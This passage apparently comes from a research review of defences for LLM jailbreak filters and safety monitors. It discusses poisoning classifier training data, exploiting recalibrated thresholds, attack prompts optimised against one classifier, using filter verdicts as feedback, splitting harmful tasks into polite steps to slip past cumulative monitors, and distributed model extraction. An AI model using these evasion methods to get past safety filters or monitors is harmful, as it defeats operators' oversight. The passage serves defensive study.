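For defenders, the main burden is finding and labelling the attacks they missed. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the security company Sangfor updates its filter. Specialists look for new techniques in customer feedback, internal exercises, research papers and security forums. They confirm each technique and supply a description with at least 30 examples, which software uses to generate training data. Thirty examples may be hard to find if an attack resembles routine legal work and nobody has noticed it. Adding examples can also reduce detection of other attack families, as it did with MTK's reference set.

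Learning from unlabelled traffic takes less work, but the detector then treats the attacks it missed as normal. Suppose the detector that catches 42 of 100 attacks in a million prompts builds its next reference set from a sample of 40,000 prompts it passed. That set would include about two of the 58 missed attacks. Because T3 draws large balls around isolated reference prompts, even two could make similar attacks look more typical.

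Recalibrated thresholds have the same weakness. If an operator always flags the top 1% of recent scores and a campaign fills the top 2%, half the campaign will get through.

Attackers may also corrupt the training data. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines a system that generates variations of each new jailbreak and retrains a classifier on them, an approach that Anthropic also uses. Corrupting 1% of the training data was enough to make classifiers flag up to 100% of harmless prompts with a chosen feature, or miss up to 96% of jailbreaks. The feature could be a subject or a format, so an attacker could in principle make a filter flag ordinary legal documents.

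Testing adds to the defender's work. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks even when the classifier worked. They also warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may end up with a system that does well only on those tests, so they recommend having human testers attack the system regularly.

### Secrecy, query limits and account reviews

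Keeping a detector secret seems to help, at least against attackers who target a different one. Leong tested 49 attack prompts that one classifier scored as safe after they were optimised against it. Comparing that classifier's scores with those of Llama Guard, which the attacker hadn't targeted, flagged 37 of them. In a separate test with two closely related classifiers, an attacker with access to both defeated both on 6 of 13 prompts, compared with 1 of 6 for an attacker who targeted only one. These samples are too small to show how much secrecy helps.

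An attacker who can see a detector's verdicts may not need to know how it works. In Xin and colleagues' test, feedback from OpenAI's filter roughly tripled an automated attack's success rate. Attackers might adapt more slowly if flagged prompts were logged for later review instead of blocked, because logging doesn't immediately reveal the verdict.

There is little evidence about query limits. In one of Leong's tests, an automated attack made ten runs, each with 500 attempts to get a single prompt past a language model acting as a filter. No run succeeded, and in nine of them all the progress came in the first 50 attempts, so a limit of a few hundred attempts would have made almost no difference. Anthropic's paid testers made many more attempts than an ordinary account would need, but Cunningham and colleagues did not test whether a limit would have stopped them.

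Reviewing several messages together can help, depending on what the reviewer looks for. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that adds up signs of harm over a conversation. It flagged 12.1% of 2,526 successful jailbreaks, a lower rate than the 15.1% it flagged among the other conversations. When an attacker splits a task into polite requests, no single step adds much to the total.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a wider review that groups similar sessions and has a language model read the most suspicious ones together. The review gives more weight to evidence that appears in several sessions than to repetition within one. According to the reviewer's instructions, the policy may block legitimate security work. A law firm could have a similar problem because colleagues who use the same templates would produce many similar sessions.

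The clearest measurements of monitoring across accounts concern model extraction, in which someone copies a model by sending it many queries. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) reports that imitating ordinary users slows detection but doesn't prevent it as long as some difference from benign traffic remains, because small differences add up over several weeks. False alarms occurred at about twice the intended rate. The paper also advises operators to protect their reference and calibration data from tampering.

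Slow detection is more useful against model extraction than against jailbreaks. Copying a model takes many queries, so an operator who notices after a few weeks may still prevent most of the loss, whereas someone who wants one forbidden answer can stop as soon as they get it.
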